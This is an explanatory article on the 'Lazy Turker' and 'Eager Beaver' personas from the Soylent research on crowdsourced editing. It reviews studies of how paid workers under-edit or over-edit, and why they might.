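# Lazy Turkers and Eager Beavers: workers who edit too little or too much in crowdsourced editing

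## What are the Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver?

The Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver are two types of worker described in research on crowdsourced editing, in which an author pays strangers online to correct, shorten or reword a text. The Lazy Turker does the least work that will earn the fee. The Eager Beaver tries to help by doing more than the author asked, which creates extra work for the author. Bernstein, Little and colleagues introduced the pair in *Soylent* (2010), after a year of experiments with a word processor that sent editing jobs to paid workers.

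The Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver are patterns of behaviour, not types of person. Bernstein and colleagues call them "personas", a designer's word for invented users who stand for such patterns, and place them at opposite ends of a range of effort.

### Paid editing on Mechanical Turk

The "Turker" in the first name comes from Mechanical Turk, which Amazon opened in 2005 as a market for small jobs that people found easy and computers could not do. The market took its name from an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. A person or company, called the "requester", posted a task and a price. Workers chose tasks, did them and sent in the results. Typical jobs were labelling data, transcribing recordings and answering surveys, at a few cents each, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

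More than 500,000 people worked on Mechanical Turk at one point, according to an Amazon figure repeated in Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026). Some of them lived on what they earned there. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls relying on the site as a full-time job after an illness forced her to work from home. She writes that the work was typically underpaid, although a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines. In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk permanently on 30 September.

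Requesters paid by the task, not by the hour, and The Next Web notes that they paid nothing until they had accepted the work. A worker's income therefore depended on submitting work that a requester would accept. How closely the requester could check the work depended on the task. If the task is to decide whether a photograph shows a dog, for example, the requester can include a few photographs with known answers and reject the work of anyone who gets those wrong. A program can do this without a human reading any of the results.

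Proofreading a paragraph allows no such check because it is an open-ended task with many acceptable results. Two competent copy editors will rewrite the same clumsy sentence differently, and both versions may be fine. If the requester compares a worker's version with one model answer, good work that differs from the model looks wrong. Bernstein and colleagues make this point in a footnote to a shorter version of their paper, which *Communications of the ACM* printed in 2015 with an introduction by Kittur (2015), a crowd work researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. A requester could read every edit carefully, but an author with time to do that would have little need for a hired proofreader.

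Kittur asks readers to imagine giving their next paper to a hundred workers and telling them to improve anything they find. Several workers would fix the same sentence in different ways, some would disagree about what the paper needs, and any of them might lack the expertise or the understanding of the whole paper that a good edit requires.

Soylent, an add-in for Microsoft Word, was an attempt to make such a crowd useful. It had three tools. One shortened a passage, one proofread it, and one let the writer describe any other task in plain English, such as changing a passage from past to present tense. Each tool posted tasks on Mechanical Turk and brought the results back into the document. In tests of the first two tools, the tasks paid 4 to 8 cents each. Bernstein and colleagues dealt with 8,809 workers over 2,256 tasks during the project. Their rule of thumb was that roughly 30% of the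 raw results on open-ended tasks were poor, and they described the two personas to explain what poor work looked like.

### Two edits to a school essay

Both main examples use the same paragraph from a website of high-school essays. In five sentences, the student argues that loneliness is a frequent theme of John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, but that only the pursuit of dreams is present throughout. The paragraph is full of mistakes. In the third sentence, the student writes "is must be present" for "it must be present". The last sentence joins two complete statements with only a comma. Several phrases are awkward but not plainly wrong, such as the claim that the theme "occurs during many circumstances".

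Bernstein and colleagues asked workers to proofread this paragraph. One worker inserted a single character, correcting the spelling of "comradeship" in the fourth sentence, and submitted the result. The 2015 reprint adds that this was the only word in the paragraph that the worker's browser would have underlined, so a worker could have found it without reading the paragraph.

The edit was correct, and the only problem is what the worker left uncorrected. This is hard to notice because a requester who glances at the result sees a real correction in the right place. To discover that the worker skipped "is must be", the requester has to proofread the paragraph, which is the job they were paying the worker to do.

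In the second example, which comes from a different request, Bernstein and colleagues asked for a rewording of a phrase in the first sentence, where the student calls loneliness "the dominant theme". One worker replaced "dominant" with ten adjectives: "principal, significant, primary, preeminent, prevailing, foremost, essential, crucial, vital, critical". Bernstein and colleagues remark that the result was no longer grammatical. The author now has to read ten candidates, choose one, delete the other nine and tidy up the sentence, even though the original word was serviceable.

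Apart from those ten words, the worker left the student's sentence unchanged. The worker edited the one spot where a change was welcome, but did too much by listing many options instead of choosing one for the author.

One worker was proofreading and the other was rewording, so the two examples also don't show how different people handle the same job. Bernstein and colleagues picked them from a large body of experience and present them only as illustrations.

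Eager Beavers might also leave extra comments in the document or reformat its paragraphs, and in a list-processing task an Eager Beaver would sometimes add too much information. The proofreading tool failed to repair four of the errors it had located, each in a stretch of text with at least one other error. Bernstein and colleagues attributed these failures to Lazy Turkers who fixed only the most noticeable problem. A Lazy Turker may therefore change more than one character but still stop before finishing the requested work.

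The meaning of "Eager Beaver" soon began to broaden. A month after the conference where Bernstein and colleagues presented their system, Nieman Lab's *It's people! Meet Soylent, the crowdsourced copy editor* (2010) reported that the researchers had found "lazy" workers who did the minimum and "overeager" ones "making wholesale changes". That is a natural reading of "overeager", and workers may well have made such changes, but the ten adjectives, stray comments and reformatting are not wholesale rewrites. Anyone who cites the Eager Beaver as evidence that paid workers rewrote whole passages is relying on the journalist's interpretation.

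Bernstein and colleagues also extended the term in the 2015 reprint, where they write that the personas are not peculiar to Mechanical Turk. They give the example of Wikipedia, where many Eager Beavers try hard but introduce errors, so other editors often undo their work. Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, so if the description fits them, overdoing a job does not depend on being paid by the task. But the example mixes two complaints, that an editor did too much and that an editor got things wrong, which are better treated separately.

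### Spam and accidental errors

A worker can waste a requester's money in ways that fit neither persona. The crudest is spam, where the worker pastes in nonsense or returns the text untouched and hopes nobody looks. By contrast, the worker who corrected "comradeship" did something small but real, and the one with the ten adjectives plainly put some thought into it. In one test, Bernstein and colleagues graded results twice, once for whether the worker had understood the request and made an effort in good faith, and once for whether the result was flawless. Spam fails on good faith, while an Eager Beaver usually passes on good faith but fails on the result. A Lazy Turker is harder to judge, because the same correct edit could come from someone who honestly skimmed the paragraph and thought the rest was fine, or from someone who never read it.

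Bernstein and colleagues treat accidental errors as a separate problem from uneven effort. Workers proofreading paragraphs about *Of Mice and Men* made errors such as cutting the title to *Of Mice*, replacing grammar mistakes with new ones, and changing the text to call the book a movie. That last change is worse than anything in the two persona examples because an author who is skimming may miss it. A missed comma splice leaves the student's paragraph no worse than it was, and ten adjectives are hard to overlook, but a sentence that calls a novel a film can read smoothly. Bernstein and colleagues warn that such errors compound when one worker's output becomes the next worker's input.

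Workers can make accidental errors at any level of effort. Such errors can also occur alongside either persona's behavior, as when the ten adjectives made their sentence ungrammatical. Whether a change was needed is separate from whether it was correct. For example, a worker who replaces a good word with an equally good synonym introduces no error but still makes a change the author did not ask for.

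### Counting the two faults

Bernstein and colleagues describe the personas through examples and give no separate rate for either. Two measures can be used to compare workers with each other or people with machines. Under-editing is the share of needed changes that the editor did not make. Over-editing is the share of the editor's changes that were not needed.

Suppose that the request calls for *n* changes to a text. An editor makes *m* changes in all, and *a* of them are among those the request called for. Then:

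- under-editing = (*n* − *a*) / *n*
- over-editing = (*m* − *a*) / *m*

The two formulas have different denominators. Under-editing starts from the list of what the text needed, and over-editing starts from the list of what the editor did. (In the vocabulary of information retrieval, the first is one minus recall and the second is one minus precision.)

Take an invented paragraph that needs ten corrections, and give it to three workers.

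| Worker | Changes made | Of these, needed | Under-editing | Over-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Ben | 25 | 10 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Cleo | 8 | 4 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |

Ana is a Lazy Turker and Ben is an Eager Beaver. Cleo is both. She corrected the four mistakes she noticed, missed the other six, and replaced four correct words with synonyms she liked better. A requester might think she had proofread the paragraph well, because she made eight changes and it needed ten, but only four of her changes were corrections.

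Cleo doesn't fit on a single scale of effort from lazy to eager, because the two shares measure what happened to the text rather than how much work she put in. She may have worked as long as a careful proofreader would have. Reducing one fault also need not increase the other, since a better proofreader than Cleo would score lower on both.

The shares depend on decisions made beforehand, such as what counts as a single change. If the ten adjectives count as one replacement, the worker made one change, which the request called for, and over-editing is 0%. That is absurd for the example that gave the Eager Beaver its name. A better unit is each item the author must separately accept or reject. The worker then made ten proposals where one was needed, so over-editing is 90%. Extra comments and reformatted paragraphs also count as changes, since the author has to deal with each of them.

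There also needs to be a rule for needed corrections that a worker attempts but gets wrong. The simplest is to count the attempt as a correction made, and to count wrong changes separately. Changing "novel" to "film" then counts as both a wrong change and over-editing, because nobody had asked for that word to change.

The hardest part is deciding what the text needed. In the *Of Mice and Men* paragraph, hardly anyone would dispute that "comradeship", "is must be" and the comma splice needed fixing. If those three are the whole list, the worker who fixed only the spelling left two of three undone, or 67%. A stricter reader would add "during many circumstances" and a few more, and the same edit would score worse. The list also depends on the request. A rewording that is needed to "make this read better" can be unnecessary if the request was to "correct the mistakes". Whoever scores the edits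 should therefore write the list before looking at them.

Bernstein and colleagues used a similar procedure to test their proofreading tool. They labelled every spelling, grammar and style error they could find in five texts, then ran the tool, which located 33 of the 49 errors and repaired 29. The 20 left unrepaired amount to 41% under-editing by the definition above. Separate groups of workers found, fixed and checked the errors, so this figure measures the performance of the whole system, not how much a typical worker left undone.

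Bernstein and colleagues made no matching count of unneeded changes, though they noticed some. One of the five texts was a draft research paper whose author liked triple dashes. The workers edited the dashes, and Bernstein and colleagues conceded that the author might not have agreed.

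## How often did workers do too little or too much?

Researchers have often counted bad work on crowdsourcing sites, but they have seldom counted doing too little and doing too much separately. Bernstein and colleagues measured the quality of raw work in all three of Soylent's tools. In the shortening tests, 37 of the workers' 126 suggestions (29%) were ungrammatical. In the proofreading tests, 28 of their 62 different corrections (45%) were ungrammatical. The third tool, the Human Macro, sent workers whatever request the user had typed, and on average 70.8% of the results were flawless.

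### Why the grammar counts don't measure effort

Counting ungrammatical suggestions doesn't measure how many workers were Lazy Turkers or Eager Beavers, because a worker can do too little or too much and still submit a grammatical edit. The edit that corrected only "comradeship" was grammatical. Two synonyms joined by "or" would be too, although the author would still have to choose between them. The worker who offered ten adjectives would be counted, but only because the list made the sentence ungrammatical.

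The workers behind these figures also had little room to do too much or too little, because both tools divided finding, fixing and checking among separate groups, a workflow called Find-Fix-Verify. A worker who was rewriting could read the whole paragraph but edit only the text around one marked passage, or "patch". The counts therefore don't measure how many mistakes that worker would have missed, or how many good sentences they would have rewritten, if they had been free to edit the whole paragraph.

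Some of the 37 errors weren't the fault of any one worker. Workers could vote to delete a patch, but the tool didn't let them edit the text around the gap, and deletions often left errors in capitalization and punctuation. One technical sentence listed two items, each followed by a parenthesis. Two workers edited it, and neither could have known what the other would do. One cut the main phrase of the first item and the other cut the parenthesis of the second, so the two items no longer matched.

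### Good faith and small flaws

The Human Macro results give more evidence about effort, because Bernstein and colleagues graded them for good faith as well as accuracy. Five computer science students and five administrative staff each saw an example of a text before and after a change, and wrote a request for that change in their own words. One of the researchers wrote five more requests, and the team asked for five workers on each of the fifteen. On average, 88% of the results showed that the worker had understood the request and tried to carry it out.

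If every flawless result also showed good faith, then about 12% of the results were flawed and didn't show good faith, and another 17% were honest attempts with a flaw. So roughly three in five of the flawed results came from workers who understood the job and made an effort, though some of them may still have stopped too early.

These averages combine tasks with very different results. When users asked for a paragraph to be changed from past to present tense, every worker made a good-faith attempt, yet only 20% to 60% of the results were flawless, depending on who had written the request. Some workers missed only one verb. In a paragraph with ten verbs, that would be 10% under-editing, but the result counts as a failure just as if the worker had changed none. When users asked for advice on improving a paragraph, every result counted as flawless, presumably because it is hard to get an opinion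 wrong.

Workers came closest to the Lazy Turker when users asked for a picture to go with a paragraph, plus proof that the picture had a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse. Some workers stopped reading once they knew they needed a picture, found one and left without providing the proof. Between 25% and 40% of the results for this task did not count as good-faith attempts, and all the others were flawless. But there were at most fifteen results, and Bernstein and colleagues mention the missing proof only as an example of what went wrong, so it may not explain every failure.

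Some workers who completed a list of addresses were Eager Beavers, who put too much information in a field. Between 4% and 32% of the work on this task had a flaw, but that range also includes fields with the wrong capitals, so the share of overeager work must be lower by an unknown amount.

The personas themselves don't come from a tally of these tests but from the researchers' experience over dozens of experiments.

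### How far the 30% rule holds

Bernstein and colleagues cite the rates of ungrammatical shortenings and flawed Human Macro results, both 29%, in support of the "30% rule", their rule of thumb about poor results. The proofreading figure of 45% fits less well. If each of the 62 corrections had an independent 30% chance of being bad, 28 or more would be bad only about once in a hundred tries. The researchers had deliberately chosen paragraphs "in dire need of proofreading", which may have made the job harder than usual.

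Counting each unique correction only once may also explain part of the gap. Suppose five workers rewrite the same patch, and four send in the same correct version while the fifth sends in a wrong one. Half of the unique corrections are then wrong, although only one worker in five made a mistake. Workers are more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one, at least for spelling and simple grammar, so their raw work was probably better than 45% suggests.

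Counting only grammar errors, on the other hand, lowers the figure, since it misses fluent edits that change the meaning, such as turning a novel into a movie. The two figures of 29% therefore agree partly by luck, because one is a share of grammar errors and the other is a share of results with any flaw.

The rule is more useful for planning. Bernstein and colleagues argue that even if 30% of the work is bad, three to five workers per patch are enough to produce a usable rewrite. If workers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or about 3%. If the failure rate is 45%, that chance is about 9% with three workers and about 2% with five. In practice, several workers will fail on the same hard patch, so the real risk is higher.

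The share of poor results can also differ from the share of workers who produce them. *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (2017) describes an experiment in which workers wrote 2,600 paraphrases of 20 sentences. Half of the ungrammatical paraphrases came from 8% of the workers, and 70% of workers wrote none. Incorrect paraphrases were spread across more workers. The worst 7% wrote a quarter of them, and only 30% of workers made no mistakes. If editing is similar, a 30% failure rate could come from a few workers who do nearly everything badly, many who make occasional mistakes, or a mixture.

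### Studies that sorted workers into types

Other researchers did classify individual workers, though in jobs that involved no editing. Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling (2011), in *Worker Types and Personality Traits in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels*, paid 155 workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether pages of digitised books were relevant to a topic. They recorded how many usable labels each worker gave, how often the labels matched known answers and how long the worker took. Workers who gave few usable labels were "spammers" (37 people, or 24%). The rest fell into four types:

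- sloppy: fast and inaccurate (29 people, 19%)
- incompetent: slow and inaccurate (22 people, 14%)
- competent: fast and accurate (25 people, 16%)
- diligent: slow and accurate (42 people, 27%)

The sloppy worker is the closest match for the Lazy Turker. But the median time, 468 seconds, separated fast workers from slow ones, so about half would have been fast however hard they all worked. Of the 54 fast workers who gave usable labels, 25 were accurate, so speed alone is poor evidence of laziness.

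The accuracy scores are also unreliable for individual workers. More than half of the workers did only one task of ten pages, and on average only four or five of those pages had a known answer. The pass mark was 60%, so a worker with four checkable pages failed with two right and passed with three. Kazai and colleagues say they attach no particular importance to any one worker's label and treat the types as approximations.

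Poor work was more common in surveys. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 workers on the site CrowdFlower 34 questions. Of these workers, 432 failed at least one of two simple attention checks, and only 335 gave perfect responses. Five experts sorted the other 665 by what they had written. More than 70% of the 665 were either "fast deceivers", who typed gibberish or pasted the same answer everywhere, or "rule breakers", who ignored clear instructions, such as a request for at least five keywords.

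A rule breaker who stops at three keywords has done part of the job, like the Lazy Turker, whereas fast deceivers are spammers. Rule breakers made up about 65% of the 233 workers who passed the attention checks but gave imperfect responses. That is about 150 people, or 15% of everyone surveyed, not counting any rule breakers who failed the checks.

Gadiraju and colleagues call much of this behaviour malicious, although they concede that no one can tell from a response what its writer intended. They left some of the site's quality controls off to avoid inhibiting bad behaviour, and they paid everyone 20 cents regardless of quality. A requester who screened workers might see less bad behaviour.

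Some workers' answers also got worse during the survey. Just over half of the 665 workers gave an acceptable answer to the first open-ended question, but many of these later gave bad ones. Most of the workers who passed the attention checks and then gave a bad answer did so at the fourth open-ended answer, after answering the first set of questions properly. The same worker could therefore be conscientious at first and break the rules later, which supports treating the personas as patterns of behaviour.

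The share of bad workers also depends heavily on the task. Eickhoff and de Vries (2011), in *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*, looked for cheats by checking answers, disagreement with other workers, completion times and a trick question. They judged that 38% of workers cheated when labelling web pages as relevant or irrelevant to a search, but only 2% did when judging whether web pages suited children and answering a short survey about it. These rates differ too much for a percentage from labelling or surveys to be applied to proofreading.

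None of these studies defines a type for workers who do too much, and the tasks gave workers little opportunity to do so. A worker labeling relevance picks one option from a short list, and a respondent who lists eight keywords when asked for at least five has followed the instructions.

### Studies of rewriting

An experiment on describing photographs comes nearer to counting both faults. Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, paid workers 2 cents each to write or improve a factual description of a picture. After each revision, other workers voted on whether the old or the new version was better, and the winner went to the next worker. There were 30 pictures with five revisions each, so 150 revisions in all. Little and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Soylent, sorted them roughly by what the worker had done:

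- 31% mainly added text at the end
- 27% reworked or expanded the existing text
- 17% ignored the existing text and started over
- 13% mostly trimmed
- 11% made a very small change, such as adding a word or fixing a spelling
- 1% pasted in loosely related text from the internet

Some of the 11% who look like Lazy Turkers may have been honest workers who thought the description was already good. The "Submit" button stayed inactive until the text changed, so both they and workers who wanted the 2 cents for nothing had to change something, and one word was enough. The two groups can't be told apart without a list of what each description still needed.

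The 17% who started over would be extreme over-editors in a proofreading job. But the aim here was a good description, and starting over may have been the best way to improve a bad one. Little and colleagues don't treat it as a fault. Raters also preferred longer descriptions, and length accounted for about 30% of the variation in their scores, so a worker who added more than anyone needed could easily have scored among the best.

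*Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a job closer to editing. To test whether rewording could hide who had written an online review, the researchers had five workers reword each of 200 reviews, with instructions to keep the meaning similar and leave proper names alone. They rejected 118 of the 1,000 rewritten reviews (12%) for being too short, too long, meaningless, unfaithful or too similar to the original.

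A worker whose rewording is too similar to the original has clearly done too little, and one whose rewording is unfaithful may have done too much. The researchers give only a combined total, so each fault can account for at most 12% of the results. That is well below 30%, but the researchers were deciding whether a review was usable for their study, and a usable review can still contain needless changes and small mistakes.

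The table puts these results side by side. An empty cell means that the study has no separate figure for that fault.

| Study | Task | Measure | Share doing too little | Share doing too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | Shortening text | Ungrammatical suggestions: 29% | | |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Proofreading | Ungrammatical unique corrections: 45% | | |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Free-form requests | Results with any flaw: 29% | | |
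| Little and colleagues | Improving picture descriptions | Kind of revision | 11% (very small changes) | 17% (started over, perhaps rightly) |
| *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* | Rewording reviews | Rejected for any of five reasons: 12% | | |
| Kazai and colleagues | Judging relevance | Type of worker, from speed and accuracy | 19% (sloppy) | |
| Gadiraju and colleagues | Answering a survey | Type of worker, from the answers | At least 15% (rule breakers) | |
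| Eickhoff and de Vries | Judging relevance; judging suitability for children | Cheating workers: 38%; 2% | | |

The figures for doing too little range from 11% to 19%, but they shouldn't be averaged, because one is a share of revisions and the others are shares of workers, and each study used its own definition of too little effort.

### Why over-editing is harder to count

Only one study in the table gives a figure for workers who did too much, and that figure includes people who may have done the right thing. The other studies lack one partly because researchers wanted to stop paying for worthless answers, so they built attention checks and trick questions to catch workers who hadn't read the task. Eager Beavers have read the task, so they usually pass.

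Over-editing is also harder to score. A researcher can list a text's mistakes beforehand but not the needless changes, because a worker can make those anywhere and in any number of ways. Someone has to judge afterward whether each change was needed to fulfill the request.

That decision often depends on what the author wanted, as it did with the triple dashes in the draft research paper. Grammar correction researchers face the same problem when they choose between minimal edits, which fix only grammatical errors, and fluency edits, which also make a sentence sound natural.

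Even so, raters can look for both faults if asked. *Small but Mighty* (2020) paid workers to split long sentences into shorter ones, then had two other workers rate each result. The raters said whether any sentence needed further splitting, which is a sign of doing too little. In separate questions, they said whether the rewrite had introduced new facts or split a sentence in the wrong place. The researchers kept only the rewrites that both raters found faultless.

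Added facts are easy to spot because a rater can compare the rewrite with the original sentence. Needless rewording is harder to identify, since two careful raters could easily disagree about whether "dominant theme" needed to become "principal theme". A study that counted over-editing would therefore have to report how often its raters disagreed.

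## Why do workers do too little or too much?

Bernstein and colleagues attribute both faults to the worker's desire to signal clearly to the requester that the work is finished. Without clear guidelines, the Lazy Turker sends any signal that will do, and the Eager Beaver sends too many.

This explanation assumes that the requester sees only the text a worker sends back. A worker who reads a paragraph carefully and decides to leave it alone sends back the same text as one who never read it, so anyone who wants to show that they did the job has to change something. Correcting "comradeship" and replacing "dominant" with ten adjectives both produce visible changes, though the second produces more.

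If signalling explains both faults, a clear description of the finished job should reduce both, because workers would no longer have to guess what counts as proof that they did the work. Workers should also change a paragraph that has no mistakes. Bernstein and colleagues tested neither prediction. Their explanation is two sentences long and reappears almost word for word in Bernstein's doctoral thesis, *Crowd-Powered Systems* (2012), where the Lazy Turker is called the "Lazy Worker".

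The explanation also leaves out why workers differ. Two people can get the same vague request and be equally keen to show they have finished, yet one makes a single change and the other makes ten. The difference must come from something else, such as how little work they think will be accepted, what the job pays, how much they fear rejection, or how they read the request.

### Stopping when the work seems good enough

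People "satisfice" when they stop at the first result that seems good enough to pass. Bernstein and colleagues describe the Lazy Turker in almost the same way. If that description is right, we would expect workers to put in less effort when a requester has lower standards for accepting work.

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, used records of very large jobs on Mechanical Turk to check whether workers' accuracy changed over time. Workers described parts of pictures, wrote questions and answers about pictures, or checked other workers' answers, and some did so for months. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy hardly changed. From start to end, it went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking.

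A few workers did find a way to do less. They wrote sentences general enough to fit almost any picture and used them repeatedly. The sentences were true, so they counted as accurate. To find these workers, Hata and colleagues measured how varied each person's wording was and set a cut-off well below the average. About 7% of the workers who described pictures and about 2% of those who wrote questions fell below it, though these percentages depend on the cut-off. Much like the worker who corrected only "comradeship", these workers submitted something correct that took almost no effort.

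Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers adjust to the requester's standard. They paid 1,134 workers to judge whether descriptions matched pictures, and hid three questions with known answers in each batch of 58. Half the workers risked rejection if they scored below a standard of 96% on the last 30 hidden questions. For the other half, the standard was 70%. Some workers in each group could see the standard and their own score, and the rest could see neither.

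Workers with the 70% standard scored far above what they needed, averaging between 93% and 94%. Those with the 96% standard averaged between 94% and 95%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The stricter standard mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 quit once their score dropped below it.

This is good evidence against the idea that workers generally let their work fall to the lowest standard a requester will accept. But the hidden questions were very easy. One asked whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress, so a worker could save little effort by getting it wrong. Hata and colleagues also admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 95%, which probably kept out many careless ones. And consistent workers are not necessarily thorough, since someone could consistently correct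 just one word in every paragraph for months.

Proofreading makes it easier for workers to slack off, because each extra reading may turn up another mistake. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 workers to find 20 typos that the researchers had planted in an article of 500 to 700 words. They promised half of the workers the basic fee of 50 cents if they found at least one typo, and the first typo always came before the third line. The other half received no such promise, as is usual on Mechanical Turk. Among workers not offered a bonus, those with the promise found 1.5 fewer typos on average.

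The promise raised under-editing of the 20 planted typos by 7.5 percentage points, so at least some proofreaders adjust their effort to what they believe the requester will accept. Hata and colleagues probably got different results because their task was easy yes-or-no questions, where extra care gains little. Editing a paragraph is much more like hunting for typos than answering those questions.

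The signalling explanation does not easily account for the same result. "Find at least one typo" is about as clear as a guideline can be, yet it made the work worse. A clear guideline can reduce under-editing only if it describes the whole job. Soylent's own shortening tool used a similar instruction, to find "at least one area" to cut, which is also clear but can be satisfied with very little work.

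### Does better pay buy better editing?

Raising the fee may not help when workers do too little on a task. Mason and Watts tested higher pay on Mechanical Turk in *Financial Incentives and the Performance of Crowds* (2009). According to Ho and colleagues' summary, it led workers to complete more tasks but did not improve their work on each one. This may be because the better-paid workers felt underpaid too. However much they were paid, workers said the job should have paid somewhat more.

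Bernstein and colleagues found the same with Soylent. When they paid less, the later stages slowed down, but the edits were just as good.

Other researchers tried paying extra for good work, with mixed results. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013), the size of the bonus alone made no difference to quality or effort. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, they worked harder and better if the second bonus was larger than the first, and less hard and less well if it was smaller. *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters* (2011) compared financial and social incentives and found that work was most accurate when pay depended on predicting other workers' answers.

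Ho and colleagues argue that the payment amounts explain much of the disagreement. In the 2013 experiments, workers earned a basic fee of 1 cent and could get a bonus of 4 to 32 cents. Even the smallest bonus was four times the fee, so it may already have drawn as much effort as workers could give, and the experiments had no group without a bonus for comparison. The 2011 experiment offered only 3 cents on top of 30, which may have been too little to motivate workers.

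In their own proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues offered some workers an extra dollar if they found 75% of the typos that other workers had found. These workers found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus. But workers who got the extra dollar regardless of how many typos they found also found 1.3 more.

The second result seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues prefer the explanation that workers always suspect a requester may reject poor work, and try harder to avoid this when they have more money to lose. The workers learned about the extra dollar only after accepting the job, so gratitude might also have motivated them, but in a further experiment Ho and colleagues found that it made no difference whether workers heard about the money before or after accepting. They suggest that in earlier studies, either the tasks were so easy that people did well for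 any fee, or the instructions had already given workers an idea of how much was enough.

Paying proofreaders more slightly reduces how much they leave undone. Raising total pay from 50 cents to $1.50 reduced under-editing by 6.5 percentage points. The effect may be smaller or absent on other tasks. Ho and colleagues tried four tasks and found that bonuses helped only where workers who spent more time also did better work.

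The experiment also gives some support to the signalling explanation. Promising to pay workers for a single typo had no significant effect on those who could earn the dollar by reaching 75%. Ho and colleagues suggest that the 75% mark may have given workers a clear goal. If so, a clear guideline helps when it sets a high target. But these workers also had a dollar to gain, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the goal and the money.

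We can learn little about over-editing from any of this. Ho and colleagues measured quality by the number of real typos workers found. A bonus for finding more mistakes could encourage workers to report some that aren't there, but counting only real typos would not detect this.

### Piecework and the fear of rejection

Employers paid by the task long before Mechanical Turk. *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* (Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi, 2017) compares crowd work with piecework, in which workers are paid for each item they produce. Piecework spread through farming, textiles and the railways in the nineteenth century. Among metalworkers, the share on piece rates rose from 11% in 1938 to 60% in 1942, then fell to 8% by 1961. Historians attribute the fall partly to employers finding it too hard to judge the quality of complicated work. If quality is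 harder to measure than quantity, piece rates encourage people to produce more work of lower quality.

Some early employers avoided this problem by choosing work that was easy to check. George Airy, a nineteenth-century astronomer, divided the calculations for his tables into simple steps and mailed them to young men with a basic knowledge of mathematics. Two of the men did each calculation, and another person compared the answers. Airy's method doesn't work for an open-ended task such as editing.

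Soylent's piece rates paid for very little working time. Workers on its proofreading tool earned 6 cents for finding errors, 8 cents for fixing one and 4 cents for checking the results. Bernstein and colleagues report a median working time of 2.8 minutes, apparently for all three steps together. At that pace, a worker who did one task of each kind would earn 18 cents, or just under $4 an hour. To earn $6 an hour, the rate that Ho and colleagues and Hata and colleagues both aimed for, the same worker would have to finish all three tasks in 1.8 minutes. A worker who reads the paragraph a second time earns less per hour, even if they find three more mistakes.

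Piece rates and satisficing together explain the Lazy Turker better than signalling does. A worker who thinks one correction will earn the fee has no financial reason to make a second. The proofreading experiment shows that workers find fewer errors when they know one correction is enough. The signalling explanation adds only that the one correction should be easy to see.

Piece rates can't explain the Eager Beaver, though. A worker gets the same fee for typing ten adjectives as for typing one, so someone who cared only about hourly earnings would type only one.

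Fear of rejection is a more plausible explanation. A rejected worker loses the fee and gets a lower approval rating. Other requesters use that rating to decide who may take their tasks, as Hata and colleagues did, so a single rejection can mean fewer jobs later. If a worker can't tell which synonym the requester would like, offering ten may seem safer than offering one.

There is some evidence that fear of rejection makes workers do more. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, workers without a promise of payment found more typos. But this extra effort went into finding real mistakes, which is what a requester wants. In the study by Hata and colleagues, most workers who could see that they had fallen below the 96% standard left instead. No experiment described here tested whether fear of rejection leads workers to make needless changes, so this explanation of over-editing is plausible but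 unproven.

### Volunteers and professionals

Pay and rejection can't fully explain Eager Beavers if Wikipedia's volunteers also include them, as Bernstein and colleagues claim. In his thesis, Bernstein supports the claim with a 2009 study by Krieger, Stark and Klemmer, but he doesn't say how often other editors undo Eager Beavers' edits. The rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because Wikipedians also undo vandalism, factual errors and changes they dislike.

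Bernstein writes that many people on social networks respond to posts just to look engaged, without any deep interest in them. This is probably the best example of signalling in either account, because the response has no other purpose. It suggests that people will act like lazy workers, making a token effort for an audience, even when nobody pays them.

When professional revisers over-edit, they often make "preferential changes", replacing acceptable wording with wording they like better. Post-editors, who correct machine translations, can do the same. Professionals may make these changes out of taste or habit, without needing to prove that they have read the text. Knowing how often they do so would not show whether low-paid crowd workers over-edit more, because there is no comparable rate for crowd workers.

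Under-editing also happens outside low-paid crowds. One sentence in the Soylent paper has "introduce" where the grammar requires "introducing". In a footnote to the 2015 reprint, Bernstein and colleagues say that eight authors, six reviewers and Word's grammar checker all missed the error. Soylent's proofreading tool later caught it. Those fourteen people had good reason to want a correct paper, and none of them was trying to earn a few cents with as little work as possible.

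A missed error is therefore weak evidence of laziness, since the worker may not know enough to see it. One of the texts that Bernstein and colleagues used to test the proofreading tool contained "GUI" (graphical user interface) where the author meant the plural. The workers didn't know what a GUI was, so they left the word alone, and a bonus would not have helped them catch the error.

### When the request is to blame

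Requesters see only the result and often hold the worker responsible for it. Alkhatib and colleagues write that workers are blamed for poor work whether or not it was their fault, and that workers resent this. Alkhatib and colleagues criticise researchers who blame bad results on "malicious" workers, a word that Gadiraju and colleagues also used.

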